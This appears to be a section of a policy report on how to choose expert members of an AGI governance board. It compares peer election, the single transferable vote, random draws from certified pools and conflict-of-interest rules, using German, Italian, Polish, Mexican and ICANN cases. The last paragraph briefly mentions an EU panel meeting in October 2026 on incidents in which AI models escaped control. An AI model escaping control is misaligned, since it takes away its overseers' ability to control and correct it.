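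Candidates must do independent research. Universities, learned societies and a donors' association nominate them, and the DFG's Senate approves the final list. Each subject must have at least two candidates per seat and usually has no more than three. If there are too few nominees, the Senate adds its own. If there are too many, those with the most nominations get priority, and the DFG draws lots to break ties. It doesn't reveal who nominated whom until after the vote, partly to help voters decide independently, according to the DFG's *Infoblatt Erstellung Kandidierendenliste* (2026).

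The Senate could use its right to add candidates to influence the result, but the additions have had little effect. The DFG's *Zahlen zur Fachkollegienwahl 2023* (2024) records that the Senate added 185 of the about 1,630 candidates, either because a subject had too few candidates or because it had too few women or men. Of the 185, 53 (29%) won seats, compared with 40% of all candidates. The DFG's General Assembly, not the government, elects 36 of the Senate's 39 members, and the other three are the heads of German academic organisations. A ministry with the same right could add its own people to any ballot that was short of candidates, though researchers would still have to vote for them.

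In elections to the review boards of the German Research Foundation (DFG), each voter has six votes, which can be split among subjects, with up to three for any one candidate. The candidates with the most votes win, whatever the turnout. The DFG runs the online count while an outside commissioner observes. The DFG's Senate approves the candidate list, appoints the commissioner and rules on complaints, so it judges an election it helped to set up. This may be acceptable for boards that assess grant applications, but an AGI governance board should leave complaints to a court.

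In 2023, 36% of eligible researchers voted (54,068 of 148,281). Turnout was 52% in 1991, but the electorate has since doubled, and the number of people voting has risen by 42%. Turnout ranged from 5% at one voting centre to 87% at another. Most centres serve a single institution, so an institution that gets its staff to vote can have much more influence than its size would suggest.

A minimum turnout requirement can give a hostile minority a veto. Suppose 1,000 people may vote and the election is valid only if 500 do. If 450 independent voters and 150 government supporters plan to take part, the 150 are too few to win, but they can void the election by not voting. High turnout can also be misleading. KonsortSWD reported that 83% of registered voters took part in an election for the German Data Forum, a federal advisory board, but people had to register beforehand, so the figure leaves out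 anyone who wasn't interested enough to register.

Academic associations already campaign in the DFG's elections. *2023 DFG Review Board Election*, published by the economists' association Verein für Socialpolitik, lists the association's nominees who won. The business academics' association VHB promoted its own candidates and endorsed the economists' candidates in other subjects (VHB, 2023). Such campaigning does little harm when the associations mostly represent disciplines.

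The DFG's elections show that a large peer election is practical, but they are weak evidence that one could withstand a determined government. The DFG's 649 members share the work across 214 subjects, so a ministry would gain little by placing a few allies among them. It would have more reason to target a seven-member board that can stop an AGI project.

### Who counts as a peer in AI

German institutions can check whether a voter has a doctorate and an employment contract. The field of AI risk has no comparable test for who may vote, and each plausible electorate would probably choose a different board.

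Authors at the main machine-learning conferences would be a large, easily verified electorate, but most of them don't study catastrophic risk. Judging by Field's survey, they would probably elect a less worried board than safety researchers would. Academy fellows would tend to choose eminent people late in their careers. Laboratory staff know frontier models best, but they have a financial interest in the board's decisions.

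Letting all of these people vote doesn't avoid the problem, because the largest group would have the most influence. Safety researchers made up only 9% of Field's respondents, and their share of an electorate that included every conference author would probably be smaller.

Large employers and governments could also create voters by adding names to papers, since a machine-learning paper can have dozens of authors. Requiring each voter to have been lead author on two papers in the past five years would make this harder. The founders could also count only papers published before they announced the election, but that would work only for the first election, because later ones need to admit new researchers.

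In 2000 the domain-name organisation ICANN let internet users elect five directors, one from each region of the world, and the electorate grew quickly. Anyone with an email address and a postal address could register. The NGO and Academic ICANN Study's *ICANN, Legitimacy, and the Public Voice* (2001) reports that registrations in Japan rose from 338 on 22 May to 38,931 by 31 July. Many people there feared that the country would lose its only seat on the board, and companies and industry groups began a registration drive with government support. Employers emailed their staff encouraging them to register, and later told them whom to vote for. China's registrations rose from 41 to 33,670 over the same period, apparently helped by a prize draw for a free computer.

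Masanobu Katoh, the candidate backed by the Japanese government and several large companies, won 78% of the Asia-Pacific vote. The organisers of the Japanese campaign had read the election rules beforehand and found nothing that prohibited what they did.

It is harder to add large numbers of experts to an electoral roll than internet users, but an AGI project's host government might already employ or fund thousands of people who qualify. The rules should therefore forbid employers to tell staff how to vote, and an independent body should check the roll. ICANN's election lacked a reliable check. The Carter Center monitored the vote, and its *Report on the Global, On-Line, Direct Elections* concluded that the integrity of the voters' list was virtually impossible to assess.

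Regional seats limited the damage. Katoh received 13,913 votes, 41% of all those cast worldwide, but his supporters decided only one of the five seats. The regional seats also made representation very unequal, since 130 voters in Africa elected one director too. A campaign could have outvoted all of them by enrolling another 131 people. Reserving seats on an AGI board for safety researchers would have the same drawback. It would stop conference authors from outvoting them, but a campaign would need to enroll fewer people to outvote the smaller electorate.

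ICANN later abandoned these elections and now relies on its Nominating Committee instead.

### Block voting and the single transferable vote

Suppose 1,000 voters elect the seven experts on the example board. Under block voting, each person may vote for up to seven candidates, and the seven with the most votes win. If 550 voters agree to support the same seven candidates, each of those candidates gets at least 550 votes. No other candidate can get more than 450, so the group's candidates win all seven seats.

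A coordinated group might not need a majority to win seats. Suppose 300 voters agree on seven names while the other 700 spread their 4,900 votes over the remaining 53 candidates. Those 53 would average 92 votes each. The group would lose a seat only to someone well known enough to get more than 300 votes.

The single transferable vote (STV) divides the seats roughly in proportion to support. Voters rank the candidates, and a candidate needs a certain number of votes, called the quota, to be sure of a seat. With 1,000 voters and seven seats the quota is 1,000 ÷ 8 + 1 = 126. No more than seven candidates can reach it, because eight would need 1,008 votes. The count works as follows:

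1. Officials count first choices, and any candidate with at least 126 votes wins a seat.
2. A winner's votes above 126 pass to those voters' next choices.
3. If nobody else has reached the quota, the candidate with the fewest votes drops out, and those votes also pass to the next choices.
4. Officials repeat these steps until they have filled all seven seats.

If the 550 rank their own candidates first, they have enough votes for four quotas of 126 (504), with 46 left over. The other 450 have enough for three (378), with 72 left over. The larger group therefore wins four seats and the smaller group three, instead of the larger group winning all seven.

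The group still has a majority, so it could approve a training run alone if the board decided by simple majority. If approval took five votes out of seven, the group would need the vote of at least one of the other three members. To be sure of five seats, it would need 630 voters. STV therefore protects a minority best when the board also requires a supermajority. But STV doesn't protect very small minorities. If safety researchers were 9% of the electorate, they would have 90 of the 126 votes needed to guarantee a seat and would have to attract the rest from other voters.

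The DFG gives each voter six votes, up to three of which can go to one person. This also helps minorities, but the groups have to guess how many candidates to support. If the 550 spread their 3,300 votes evenly over seven candidates, each would get about 471. The 450 could then concentrate their 2,700 votes on five candidates, who would get 540 each and take five of the seven seats. STV makes this guesswork mostly unnecessary because surplus votes move to other candidates.

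Neither system corrects for low turnout or a padded roll. At the DFG's 36% turnout, about 365 of the 1,000 would vote, and if all 200 members of a disciplined group voted, they would make up 55% of those voting. A group with 200 of 650 voters, enough for two seats under STV, could also enrol another 350 people and win four seats with 550 of 1,000.

Officials should not publish the individual STV ballots, even without names. With 60 candidates to rank, an employer could give each member of staff a different order for the lower places, then look for that order in the published ballots to check how that person voted. Independent auditors can check the count in private.

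### Factions in Italy's judicial council

Many European countries let judges elect some members of the judicial council, the body that manages judges' careers, to keep the government from controlling the courts. These councils are a harder test of peer election than the DFG, because governments care a great deal about who becomes a judge or prosecutor.

Italy's judicial council, the Consiglio Superiore della Magistratura, handles appointments, assessments and discipline for judges and prosecutors, who elect two thirds of its members. Parliament elects the rest. Organised factions within the National Association of Magistrates, the professional body for judges and prosecutors, came to dominate the elections. In 2019, recordings revealed that Luca Palamara, a former president of the association, had met politicians and council members to discuss who should become Rome's chief prosecutor. As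 Carucci (2026) writes in *Democratic Triumph or Missed Opportunity?*, the affair exposed networks of factions and politicians that could influence the council's decisions.

Peer election kept the government from choosing these members, but politicians could still bargain with them. Factions may make this easier, because a politician can bargain with a few leaders instead of thousands of voters.

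Italy's parliament has repeatedly changed the voting rules to weaken the factions. According to Carucci, the latest change, a response to the Palamara affair, did not achieve its aims either. This is probably because factions help voters under any system. A judge in Palermo can't know most of the candidates, and a faction's endorsement is a quick way to learn what a candidate stands for.

The main defence of factions is that experts disagree about real questions, and factions let voters choose between the answers and punish a group whose members behave badly. The magistrates' association made a similar argument about accountability when it opposed a plan to choose council members by lot, which voters rejected in a referendum in March 2026. Supporters of the plan replied that the council is an administrative body and should not act as a parliament of judges.

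The supporters are right about appointments, since a prosecutor's faction should not affect a promotion. The defence of factions is stronger for an AGI governance board. Two honest experts could read the same safety case and disagree about whether to go ahead, so voters have good reason to want to know a candidate's general view of the risk. A board openly divided between cautious and optimistic members would be healthier than one drawn from a single school of thought. However, the board should have no say over jobs or research grants, because factions would be most tempted to trade these.

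### Poland's judicial council

Poland's National Council of the Judiciary selects judges, whom the president then appoints. Bodnar (2026) explains in *The National Council of the Judiciary in Poland* that the constitution requires 15 of the council's 25 members to be judges but is ambiguous about who chooses them. Until 2017, judges chose them. Bodnar is a law professor and was justice minister in the government that tried to undo the changes that followed, but the courts broadly share his view of those changes.

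In December 2017, the majority led by the Law and Justice party passed a law that let parliament make the choice and ended the sitting members' terms early. The following year, parliament elected 15 judges, many of whom, according to Bodnar, had ties to politicians.

One of the judges who lost their seats took his case to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled in *Grzęda v. Poland* (2022) that Poland had violated his right to challenge in court the early end of his term. It also found that the reform had harmed the council's independence. The same court had ruled in 2021 that the Supreme Court's new disciplinary chamber, whose judges the new council had recommended, was not a "tribunal established by law". The EU's Court of Justice also criticised the politicised appointments in several judgments.

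These rulings have not restored the old law. Law and Justice lost power in 2023, and the new majority passed two bills to return the choice to judges. President Andrzej Duda sent the first to the Constitutional Court, which kept it from taking effect. His successor, Karol Nawrocki, vetoed the second in early 2026.

Parliament's majority then got around the veto by promising to use its power under the 2017 law to elect the candidates judges had chosen. In April 2026, about 60% of judges voted on 60 candidates. All 15 winners came from a single slate endorsed by four judges' associations, according to XYZ's *National Council of the Judiciary reconstituted, but risks remain*. Block voting produces this kind of sweep, although here the winners had organised to defend judicial independence.

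On 15 May parliament elected 13 of the 15. The other two seats went to opposition candidates, because the 2017 law entitles each parliamentary group to at least one. The new council held its first meeting on 11 June and elected a chair by 18 votes to three (Rzeczpospolita, *Jest nowy przewodniczący Krajowej Rady Sądownictwa*, 2026).

The damage from the previous eight years remains. *Poland's president vetoes government bill to resolve status of illegitimately appointed judges* (Notes from Poland, 2026) reported on 1 December that President Nawrocki had vetoed a plan to settle the status of about 3,000 judges appointed through the earlier council. He argued that it would divide judges into better and worse and undermine the president's authority to appoint them. The judges' vote also has no legal force, so a different majority could ignore it when the members' four-year terms end in 2030.

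An AGI project's founding text should specify who elects the experts and be harder to change than ordinary law. If a US project were based on a statute, Congress and the president could abolish peer election as easily as they had created it. A treaty would protect peer election better, provided that the host government couldn't amend it without its partners' consent.

### Electing only some of the experts

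Peer election gives a government no formal part in the choice, which is an advantage over letting it pick from a list. But it may not select the people who are best at the work. Few voters could assess 60 candidates, so many would vote for names they recognise. Publishing each candidate's review of the same sample safety case would give voters better evidence of ability.

The founders could also limit the risk by electing only three of the seven experts and filling the other four seats by another method. Even if the government captured the whole electorate, it would win only three seats, one short of a majority. But electing only three experts would raise the STV quota among 1,000 voters from 126 to 251, so a minority would need about a quarter of the votes to be sure of electing anyone. Safety researchers might then have to rely on the other four seats to be represented on the board.

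## Random selection from a qualified pool

Founders could fill all seven seats by random draw, or only the seats that experts don't elect. Nobody chooses who is drawn, so a government has nobody to persuade at the appointment stage, but it can still try to influence who gets into the pool.

### How a draw works

1. An independent body checks every applicant against the published requirements and certifies all those who meet them, without ranking them.
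2. It publishes the names in a numbered list and allows a few weeks for objections. Candidates confirm in writing that they will serve.
3. If the founders want a balance of fields or regions, the body divides the pool into groups, called strata, and gives each a fixed number of seats.
4. The organisers draw names in public, by a method that outsiders can verify.
5. They keep drawing until every name has a place in the order. The first seven people take the seats, and the rest are reserves in that order, so nobody gets to choose a replacement.

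Outsiders need to be able to verify the draw because cheating is easy to hide. Suppose the organisers secretly ran the draw for the example board 40 times and announced the result they liked best. A single honest draw has about a 2.5% chance of producing a majority aligned with the government, but 40 draws have a 63% chance of producing at least one.

A good method relies on a number that nobody controls. The organisers fix the list of candidates, publish a formula and name a future event that will supply the number, such as next Saturday's national lottery. They must fix the list before the draw, because otherwise they could renumber the candidates until their favourites won. After the draw, anyone can put the winning numbers into the formula and get the same seven names. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, picks the voting members of its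 nominating committee this way.

Other checks are weaker. El Quintana Roo's *INE asigna los distritos en donde los candidatos harán campaña* reports that a notary verified the draw when Mexico's electoral institute used a computer to assign judicial candidates to campaign districts. A notary can confirm that staff followed the procedure, but probably can't tell whether the software is fair. In October 2024 Mexico's Senate drew lots for judicial posts under rules that allowed either a computer or a manual draw. A critic quoted by Vocero (2024) complained that without clear criteria, the draw could single out judges whom the ruling party found inconvenient.

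Strata guarantee balance, but they can give a government extra seats. Suppose the pool has 30 risk researchers, 20 people who have built large models and 10 specialists in testing safety-critical systems, and these groups get three, two and two seats. Each testing specialist then has a 1 in 5 chance of a seat, twice the chance of anyone else. If eight of the government's 12 candidates are testing specialists and two are in each of the other groups, the government gets an average of 2.0 seats, compared with 1.4 without strata. Seats should therefore be roughly proportional to group size, and the founders should fix the groups before anyone applies.

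### The odds on the example board

Let A be the number of government-aligned people in the pool of 60. The chance that a draw of seven includes exactly k of them is

C(A, k) × C(60 − A, 7 − k) ÷ C(60, 7)

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r people from n. Adding the results for k = 4, 5, 6 and 7 gives the chance of an aligned majority. With 12 aligned candidates, 9,500,040 of the 386,206,920 possible boards have an aligned majority, or about 2.5%.

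| Pool | Aligned candidates | Average aligned members out of seven | Chance of at least four | Chance of at least five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 12 | 1.4 | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| 60 | 24 | 2.8 | 28% | 8% |
| 60 | 30 | 3.5 | 50% | 21% |
| 30 | 12 | 2.8 | 27% | 7% |
| 20 | 12 | 4.2 | 75% | 39% |

With the original pool, random selection is far safer than letting the government pick from lists of three names, which gave it a 47% chance of a majority. But this protection disappears quickly as the aligned share of the pool grows. If half the pool is aligned, the chance of an aligned majority is exactly 50%, because neither side has an advantage and an odd number of seats rules out a tie.

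The government can improve its odds without finding new supporters by getting the certifying body to reject independent candidates. If the body rejects 30 of the 48, the government's chance of a majority rises from 2.5% to 27%, almost as much as if it had replaced 12 independent candidates with its own. If the body rejects 40, the chance rises to 75%, even though the draw itself is still fair.

When board members are drawn at random from a qualified pool, people who want to control the board will try to influence who is certified for the pool. The certifying body therefore needs the same protection from the government as a search committee would. It should have to admit everyone who meets the qualifications, with no limit on numbers, and rejected applicants should be able to appeal to a court.

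### Mexico's electoral institute

Mexico's National Electoral Institute (INE), which runs the country's elections, has a president and ten other councillors. The constitution requires the lower house of Congress to elect them for nine-year terms by a two-thirds majority of the members present, according to the house's official record (Cámara de Diputados, *Diario de los Debates*, 2023). A technical committee first evaluates the applicants and proposes five for each seat. Party leaders then try to agree on a name from each list. If no agreement wins the required two-thirds vote by the deadline, the house draws the winners from the lists by lot. If the house doesn't do so in time, the Supreme Court holds the draw.

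The constitution gave the committee seven members. A body of party leaders in the house named three, the National Human Rights Commission two, and the national transparency institute two, so politicians directly appointed only a minority. Even so, MVS's *Morena justifica perfiles afines en el Comité de Evaluación* (2023) reported that February that Morena, the party of President Andrés Manuel López Obrador, was defending a committee on which five members shared its outlook.

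Four seats on Mexico's National Electoral Institute (INE), including the presidency, were about to fall vacant. Maite Azuela, a member of the selection committee, said in Milenio's *Entrevista / Maite Azuela* (2023) that 92 people had reached the last stage, and that many had long experience of elections and a record of independence. The committee cut them to 20. Independence was one of the criteria, but the finalists included the sister of the labour secretary and the brother of a former minister, according to El País's *El comité técnico selecciona a 20 finalistas para el INE* (2023). Azuela voted against those two and four others.

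Critics disagreed about how many of the 20 finalists were close to the government. Luis Espinosa Cházaro, an opposition leader, told Reforma (2023) that nobody had linked 14 of them to Morena. In an opinion column, Isabel Uribe counted at least 12 as close to officials through work, party or family. Both counts are judgments about ties, and a minister's relative may still be impartial.

The way the committee distributed the contested candidates mattered more than how many there were. It put four of the six Azuela contested on the five-name list for the presidency, which the electoral tribunal had restricted to women. If the six had been spread evenly across the four lists, the chance of drawing one of them as president would have been 30%. By Azuela's count, it was 80%. *Perfilan a morenistas para encabezar INE* (2023) also counted four of the five as close to the president's movement. Reforma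 counted all five, which would mean the draw was certain to produce a president close to the movement.

Morena lacked a two-thirds majority in the house, but lists like these gave it little reason to compromise. According to El País' *Morena descarta cualquier acuerdo con la oposición* (2023), its leader in the house announced that the party preferred selection by lot. LPO's *Adán dinamita los consensos en San Lázaro* (2023) cites unnamed sources in the house who said the opposition had lost when the committee was formed.

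The house held the draw on 31 March, the first in the 27 years of the INE and its predecessor, according to Vocero (2023). Officials printed each name on security paper, every secretary of the house signed each slip, and the slips went into a transparent urn. The secretaries who handled them could not carry electronic devices or wear anything on their hands or arms that might hide a slip, and the congressional television channel filmed them.

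Guadalupe Taddei became president. She was one of the six candidates Azuela had opposed, and Reuters reported that she was related to some of López Obrador's political appointees, though López Obrador said he didn't know her personally. Bertha Alcalde, the labour secretary's sister, was on the same list and lost. The random draw therefore kept the government from choosing among the five candidates on the list, but it could not change whom the committee had put there.

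López Obrador defended the result, saying that a committee had examined Taddei and that no procedure could be more transparent than a draw, Vocero reported. Morena's leader in the house said the draw had ended the tradition of sharing out seats among parties and friends, according to Dossier Político's *Consejeros del INE serán elegidos por tómbola* (2023). This is a fair criticism of the old system, in which parties needed each other's votes and could trade seats for them. But a bargain between parties at least gives the opposition a veto, which it did not have over the committee's lists. The leader of the only party group that voted against the draw called it a sham that bypassed the will of the house, according to Radio Fórmula's *Jorge Álvarez Máynez calificó de simulación y una vergüenza* (2023).

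The conservative National Action Party (PAN) challenged the appointments of Taddei and one other councillor in court. It argued that they were ineligible and unsuitable, but did not dispute the draw. The Tribunal Electoral del Poder Judicial de la Federación upheld both appointments on 19 April 2023 (*SUP-JE-1172/2023*).

Three more seats came up in 2026. Mexico had abolished the transparency institute by then, and the committee listed by Cámara de Diputados (2026) had only five members, three of whom the party leaders had named. The house could still have fallen back on drawing lots, but it approved all three councillors by 334 votes to 127, according to The Rio Times' *Mexico’s Electoral Council Gets Three New Members* (2026). One was a former adviser to President Claudia Sheinbaum with no experience of running elections.

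Mexico's experience suggests two rules for an AGI governance board. The founders should make random selection the normal method, because as a fallback it applies only when the government lacks the votes to appoint its own candidates. They should also draw from the whole certified pool rather than from shortlists. Azuela's six made up 30% of the shortlists but less than 7% of the 92 people in the last stage.

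### Italy's referendum

Italy considered using lots to weaken the factions that dominate elections to its judicial council. Giorgia Meloni's government proposed replacing the council with one for judges and another for prosecutors. Apart from two senior office-holders, two thirds of each council's members would be drawn by lot from all judges or all prosecutors, as Carucci explains. Parliament would elect a list of law professors and lawyers with at least 15 years' practice, and the other third would be drawn by lot from that list.

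These two draws would have offered very different protection. A government can't easily change who is a judge, but a parliamentary majority could have filled the list of professors and lawyers with its allies. Verfassungsblog's *Neither What Italy Needed, Nor What it Deserved* (2026) points out that the reform set no length for the list and didn't guarantee the opposition a role in compiling it. If parliament had elected exactly as many people as there were seats, the draw would have had no effect.

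Supporters argued that members chosen by lot would owe nothing to a faction. Opponents objected that such members would not be accountable to other judges, and they feared that splitting the council would be a first step toward putting prosecutors under the justice minister.

The accountability argument has some merit for an AGI board, since random selection gives experts no way to vote out a member whose judgment has been poor. But it does give each school of thought, on average, a share of the seats proportional to its share of the pool, without anyone having to organise a faction.

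Italian voters rejected the reform in March 2026, with 53.75% against, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The results of the confirmatory Constitutional Referendum on Justice* (2026). The result is little evidence of how voters viewed selection by lot, because the same vote covered separate careers for judges and prosecutors and a new disciplinary court. Verfassungsblog attributes the result partly to growing opposition to Meloni's government. Carucci, who thought the reform reasonable, cites an analysis that attributes 60% of the "no" votes to a wish to preserve the original constitution.

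### Experiments on leaders chosen by lot

In 1718 the University of Basel began drawing lots to stop powerful families from controlling its professorships. If more than three candidates were eligible, the professors divided by lot into three groups. Each group proposed one candidate by secret vote, and a final draw decided among the three. A family that controlled one group could therefore give its candidate only a 1 in 3 chance of the post.

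In *Dealing With Randomness*, the economists Osterloh and Frey argue that such procedures work against corruption and give outsiders a chance, provided that someone preselects the candidates carefully. In *How to prevent leadership hubris?* (2020), Berger, Osterloh and colleagues modeled a laboratory experiment on the Basel method to test whether choosing leaders by lot also changes how they behave.

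Berger and colleagues divided 864 students in Zurich into 144 groups of six, and everyone answered general-knowledge questions under time pressure. In a third of the groups, the person with the highest score became leader. In another third, the leader was drawn by lot from the top three scorers, and in the rest, from all six members. The leader then chose how to divide real money among the group. The fairest of the four options gave each person 210 units, and the most selfish gave the leader 370 and each of the others 10. Berger and colleagues counted the two most selfish options as an abuse of power.

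They expected random selection to restrain overconfident leaders, meaning those who overestimated their own scores. The table gives their results for these leaders, along with figures for the other leaders calculated from their regression.

| How the group got its leader | Overconfident leaders who chose a selfish option | Other leaders who did | All leaders who did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 11 of 28 (39%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 15 of 48 (31%) |
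| Lot among the top three | 3 of 25 (12%) | 10 of 23 (43%) | 13 of 48 (27%) |
| Lot among all six | 6 of 17 (35%) | 8 of 31 (26%) | 14 of 48 (29%) |

Choosing leaders by lot from the top three candidates reduced selfish choices among overconfident leaders by 27 percentage points, a difference that would arise by chance only about 2.5% of the time. But other leaders chosen this way made more selfish choices, so the overall rate barely changed. Berger and colleagues call this second group's behaviour inconclusive and leave it for future research. A board would include both kinds of people, so it can't ignore how the second group behaves.

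Selection by lot also produced less competent leaders. Leaders with the highest score answered about seven more questions correctly than their followers, while leaders drawn by lot from the top three answered about 3.5 more.

This is weak evidence about expert boards. The participants were students who held power for a few minutes, and each leader acted alone, whereas board members have to argue with six colleagues. Dividing money also has little in common with judging a safety case, and no outsider tried to control the leaders. The case for choosing AGI board members by lot rests much more on the arithmetic of the pool than on any improvement in the members' character.

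### Objections to drawing lots

Santiago Creel, the opposition politician who presided over Mexico's lower house in 2023, called selection by lot "anti-politics" because it gives up on choosing the best candidates. He had a point, since a random draw of seven from the example board's 60 candidates has only a 12% chance of including the best one. Drawing from the 20 with the highest scores would raise that to 35%, but it would also give the scorers considerable power. If all 12 aligned candidates made the top 20, the government would have a 75% chance of a majority.

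The founders should set a demanding pass mark, for example on the review of a sample safety case, and treat everyone above it as equally qualified. Berger and colleagues' theoretical model implies that random selection works best when the preselection is good and the remaining candidates are close in ability. Random selection is the wrong method if only a handful of people in the world can do the job well, but more people than that can probably serve on a board that reviews evidence prepared by technical staff.

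A member chosen by lot also has no mandate, because nobody voted for them or judged them better than the other candidates. A president who wants to train a model could use that to attack the board. The board's authority would have to come from the law that created it and from the reasons it published for its decisions. Courts already rely on randomly selected jurors, but a jury usually sits for one case, and a board that repeatedly blocked a national project would face much more hostility. Electing some of the members would help, because they could defend the board's decisions as representatives of their profession.

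Random selection can also leave a small board unbalanced. If 15 of the 60 candidates were safety researchers, a simple draw for seven seats would select none of them about 12% of the time. If 20 were women, about a quarter of draws would produce a board with no more than one woman. Filling a set number of seats from each group, or stratum, prevents both problems, but dividing seven seats by field, sex and region at once would make some groups tiny. The founders should choose the one or two divisions that matter most to the board's work.

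Stratifying the draw can't balance allegiance, because only the government knows which 12 candidates are aligned with it. In a simple draw, about one board in 40 would have a government-aligned majority by chance. Requiring five votes out of seven to approve a training run would cut the risk of government control to about one in 400. This protection also depends on limits on dismissal, because a government that could remove members freely could force new draws until it liked the result.

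Finally, some candidates will refuse to serve. They may have better-paid jobs, or a ministry may have warned their university about its funding. Suppose half of the 48 independent candidates would turn down a seat, while all 12 aligned candidates would accept. The pool of people willing to serve shrinks to 36, and the chance of an aligned majority rises from 2.5% to 15%. Filling refused seats from a reserve list in the order drawn doesn't prevent this, because the next person who accepts is more likely to be aligned than a random member of the original pool.

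Asking for written consent before the draw removes people who are unwilling to serve and lets the certifying body recruit more candidates if too few remain. A proper salary and a right to return to one's old job would make late refusals rarer. The board should publish how many people withdraw after the draw. One or two withdrawals would be normal, but somebody should investigate if ten independent professors in a row withdrew, citing prior commitments.

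## Conflict-of-interest rules for experts from frontier laboratories

Many of the people who understand frontier models best have worked for a frontier laboratory, taken research money from one or considered working there. A board that accepted them all without conditions might serve the laboratories, but excluding them all would shrink the pool of candidates and could increase the share who are aligned with the government. Conflict-of-interest rules therefore affect government control as well as corporate influence.

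The direction of the bias depends on the laboratory's relationship to the project. If the laboratory builds the project's models under contract, its shareholders gain when the board approves a training run. If it competes with the project, they may gain when the board refuses one. The rules should cover both cases, because the government might hire a laboratory that was a competitor when the board was formed.

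### How ties could bias a vote

A salary is the most direct tie between an expert and a laboratory. Employees who vote against their laboratory's interests risk dismissal or a stalled career, even if nobody at the company mentions the vote.

Shares can influence an expert's vote without any pressure from the company. Someone with $2 million in shares gains $100,000 if a decision raises the price by 5%. Options, which give the right to buy shares at a fixed price, magnify the percentage gain. If the shares trade at $100, using an option to buy at $90 gains the holder $10, and a 5% rise in the share price increases that to $15. Options also encourage risk-taking, because the holder can choose not to use them if the shares fall below $90.

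A laboratory that funds a professor's research can usually decide whether to renew the grant. Computing credits, which let researchers use a company's models or machines for free, may matter more than cash because universities can rarely afford to work at the company's scale. METR, where Hastings-Woodhouse would look for board members, says it takes no payment from laboratories for its evaluations but has received free access and credits from them. An expert who depends on such access has a reason not to antagonise the company that provides it.

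A laboratory's investors may also fund experts, for example as donors to a non-profit. This tie is weaker, since people often donate for different reasons than they invest. But an organisation with one large donor might hesitate to damage that donor's fortune.

Hopes of future employment are harder to detect because they leave no record. A member who wants to join a laboratory after leaving the board has a reason to be agreeable toward it, and may not have told anyone about the plan.

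Some former employees have also signed non-disparagement terms, which are promises not to criticise the company. In 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign such terms or risk losing equity they had already earned. Jacob Hilton, who had left OpenAI the year before and now sits on the EU's scientific panel, wrote that he had signed only to avoid that loss. OpenAI then released former employees from the terms. A board member bound by a similar promise could vote against the company but might not be able to publish the reasons. If the agreement was confidential, the other members wouldn't know why the member was staying silent.

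People who leave a laboratory may keep friends there, or may have left in anger. A grievance can bias a vote as much as loyalty can, but the rules should be cautious about treating it as a conflict of interest. If public criticism of a laboratory counted as a conflict, the board would lose most of the people who had warned about that laboratory's models, and a government that wanted the models approved could cite the rule to exclude them.

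### What each remedy costs

Disclosure is the least burdensome remedy, and it works best when someone has the power to act on it. Members list their ties, and other people decide how much to trust their votes. Members give up some privacy, and the incentive remains. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports an experiment in which people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimates were too high. Those advisers gave more inflated advice when they had to disclose the incentive, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough.

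Recusal means standing aside from a decision in which one has an interest. It suits a body that handles many unrelated cases, such as a DFG review board, where a reviewer can skip one colleague's application and assess the rest. An AGI governance board would mostly make decisions about one project. If a member's former laboratory builds the project's models, nearly every important vote affects that laboratory, and the member would have to miss most of them.

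Recusal can also change who controls the board. If two of the example board's independent members always recuse themselves and a simple majority of the other five decides, the government needs only three aligned members instead of four. A random draw of seven from the pool of 60 gives it at least three about 14% of the time, compared with 2.5% for at least four. Requiring five votes out of all seven seats is safer, because each absence then counts as a vote against and the five remaining members have to be unanimous. However, a government eager to train its model would soon object that the recusal rules were deciding the vote.

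Barring current laboratory employees from the board removes the strongest pressure on members' judgment. The board loses people with up-to-date inside knowledge, but the loss is fairly small because it can still question them as witnesses. The bar must also cover people on leave. A right to return to their old jobs would help the board recruit professors, but it would keep laboratory staff tied to their employers.

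Divestiture means selling the interest. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission forbids its commissioners and many of its staff to own shares in companies on a published list. The seller may owe a lot of tax and gives up any later rise in the price. US law lets many federal officials postpone the tax when they sell to avoid a conflict, but it excludes part-time "special government employees", a category that could include a board's experts. The law creating the board should let its experts postpone the tax too. Otherwise, a divestiture rule would be hardest on people whose shares have risen most, who are often early employees with a lot of experience.

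A cooling-off period before service gives loyalties and grievances time to fade, but it also lets technical knowledge go out of date, and two years is a long time in this field. A cooling-off period after service makes it harder for a laboratory to reward a vote with a job, but the member has to earn a living in the meantime. The project could pay departing members a year's salary, though a board salary would probably be far below what a laboratory offers. The restriction should also cover senior jobs in the host government, since a ministry can reward a vote in the same way.

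A cap on seats per employer prevents one company from dominating the board but doesn't limit the industry's total share. With a cap of two, four laboratories could fill all seven seats on the example board. A board that admitted current laboratory staff would also need to cap their total number.

### The rules of the EU and UN panels

The two main expert panels on AI use quite different rules.

| | EU scientific panel | UN scientific panel |
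|---|---|---|
| Current staff of AI companies | May not serve | May serve, with at most two members per affiliation |
| Former staff | May serve, with no waiting period | May serve, with no waiting period |
| Shares in AI companies | No specific ban, but members must declare relevant interests | No specific ban, but members must disclose conflicts |
| Publication of declarations | Required | Not required |
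| Standing aside | The Commission considers conflicts when it assigns work | No rule in the founding resolution |

The European Commission's regulation forbids members to be employed by an AI provider, or to have a contract with one that could affect their independence, during their two-year term. The call for applications from the European Commission (2025) applied the ban from the time of application. Candidates had to declare any interest that might reasonably appear to compromise their independence, including relevant circumstances of close family members. They must update the declaration whenever those circumstances change.

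The ban covers providers of any AI system, so it is much broader than a ban on frontier laboratories. Its effect on former employees is less clear. The call bars candidates with any "contractual relationship" with a provider. Read literally, that would exclude almost everyone who had ever worked for one, because stock options and confidentiality agreements are contracts. The regulation's narrower wording covers only contracts that could affect independence, which avoids this problem but requires someone to judge which contracts those are.

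The European Commission evidently doesn't disqualify experts for having worked at a frontier laboratory. Besides Hilton, its panel includes Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI until 2024, and Karl Tuyls, formerly of Google DeepMind. The Commission publishes declarations of interest, which companies, journalists and rival experts can check for omissions.

On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which models escaped control. A member with shares in one of the companies involved would have had a financial interest in how seriously the panel took the incidents. The regulation addresses such conflicts partly by having the Commission choose members for each task, in consultation with the panel's chair, so that it can avoid those with a conflict. This is much easier with 60 members than with seven.

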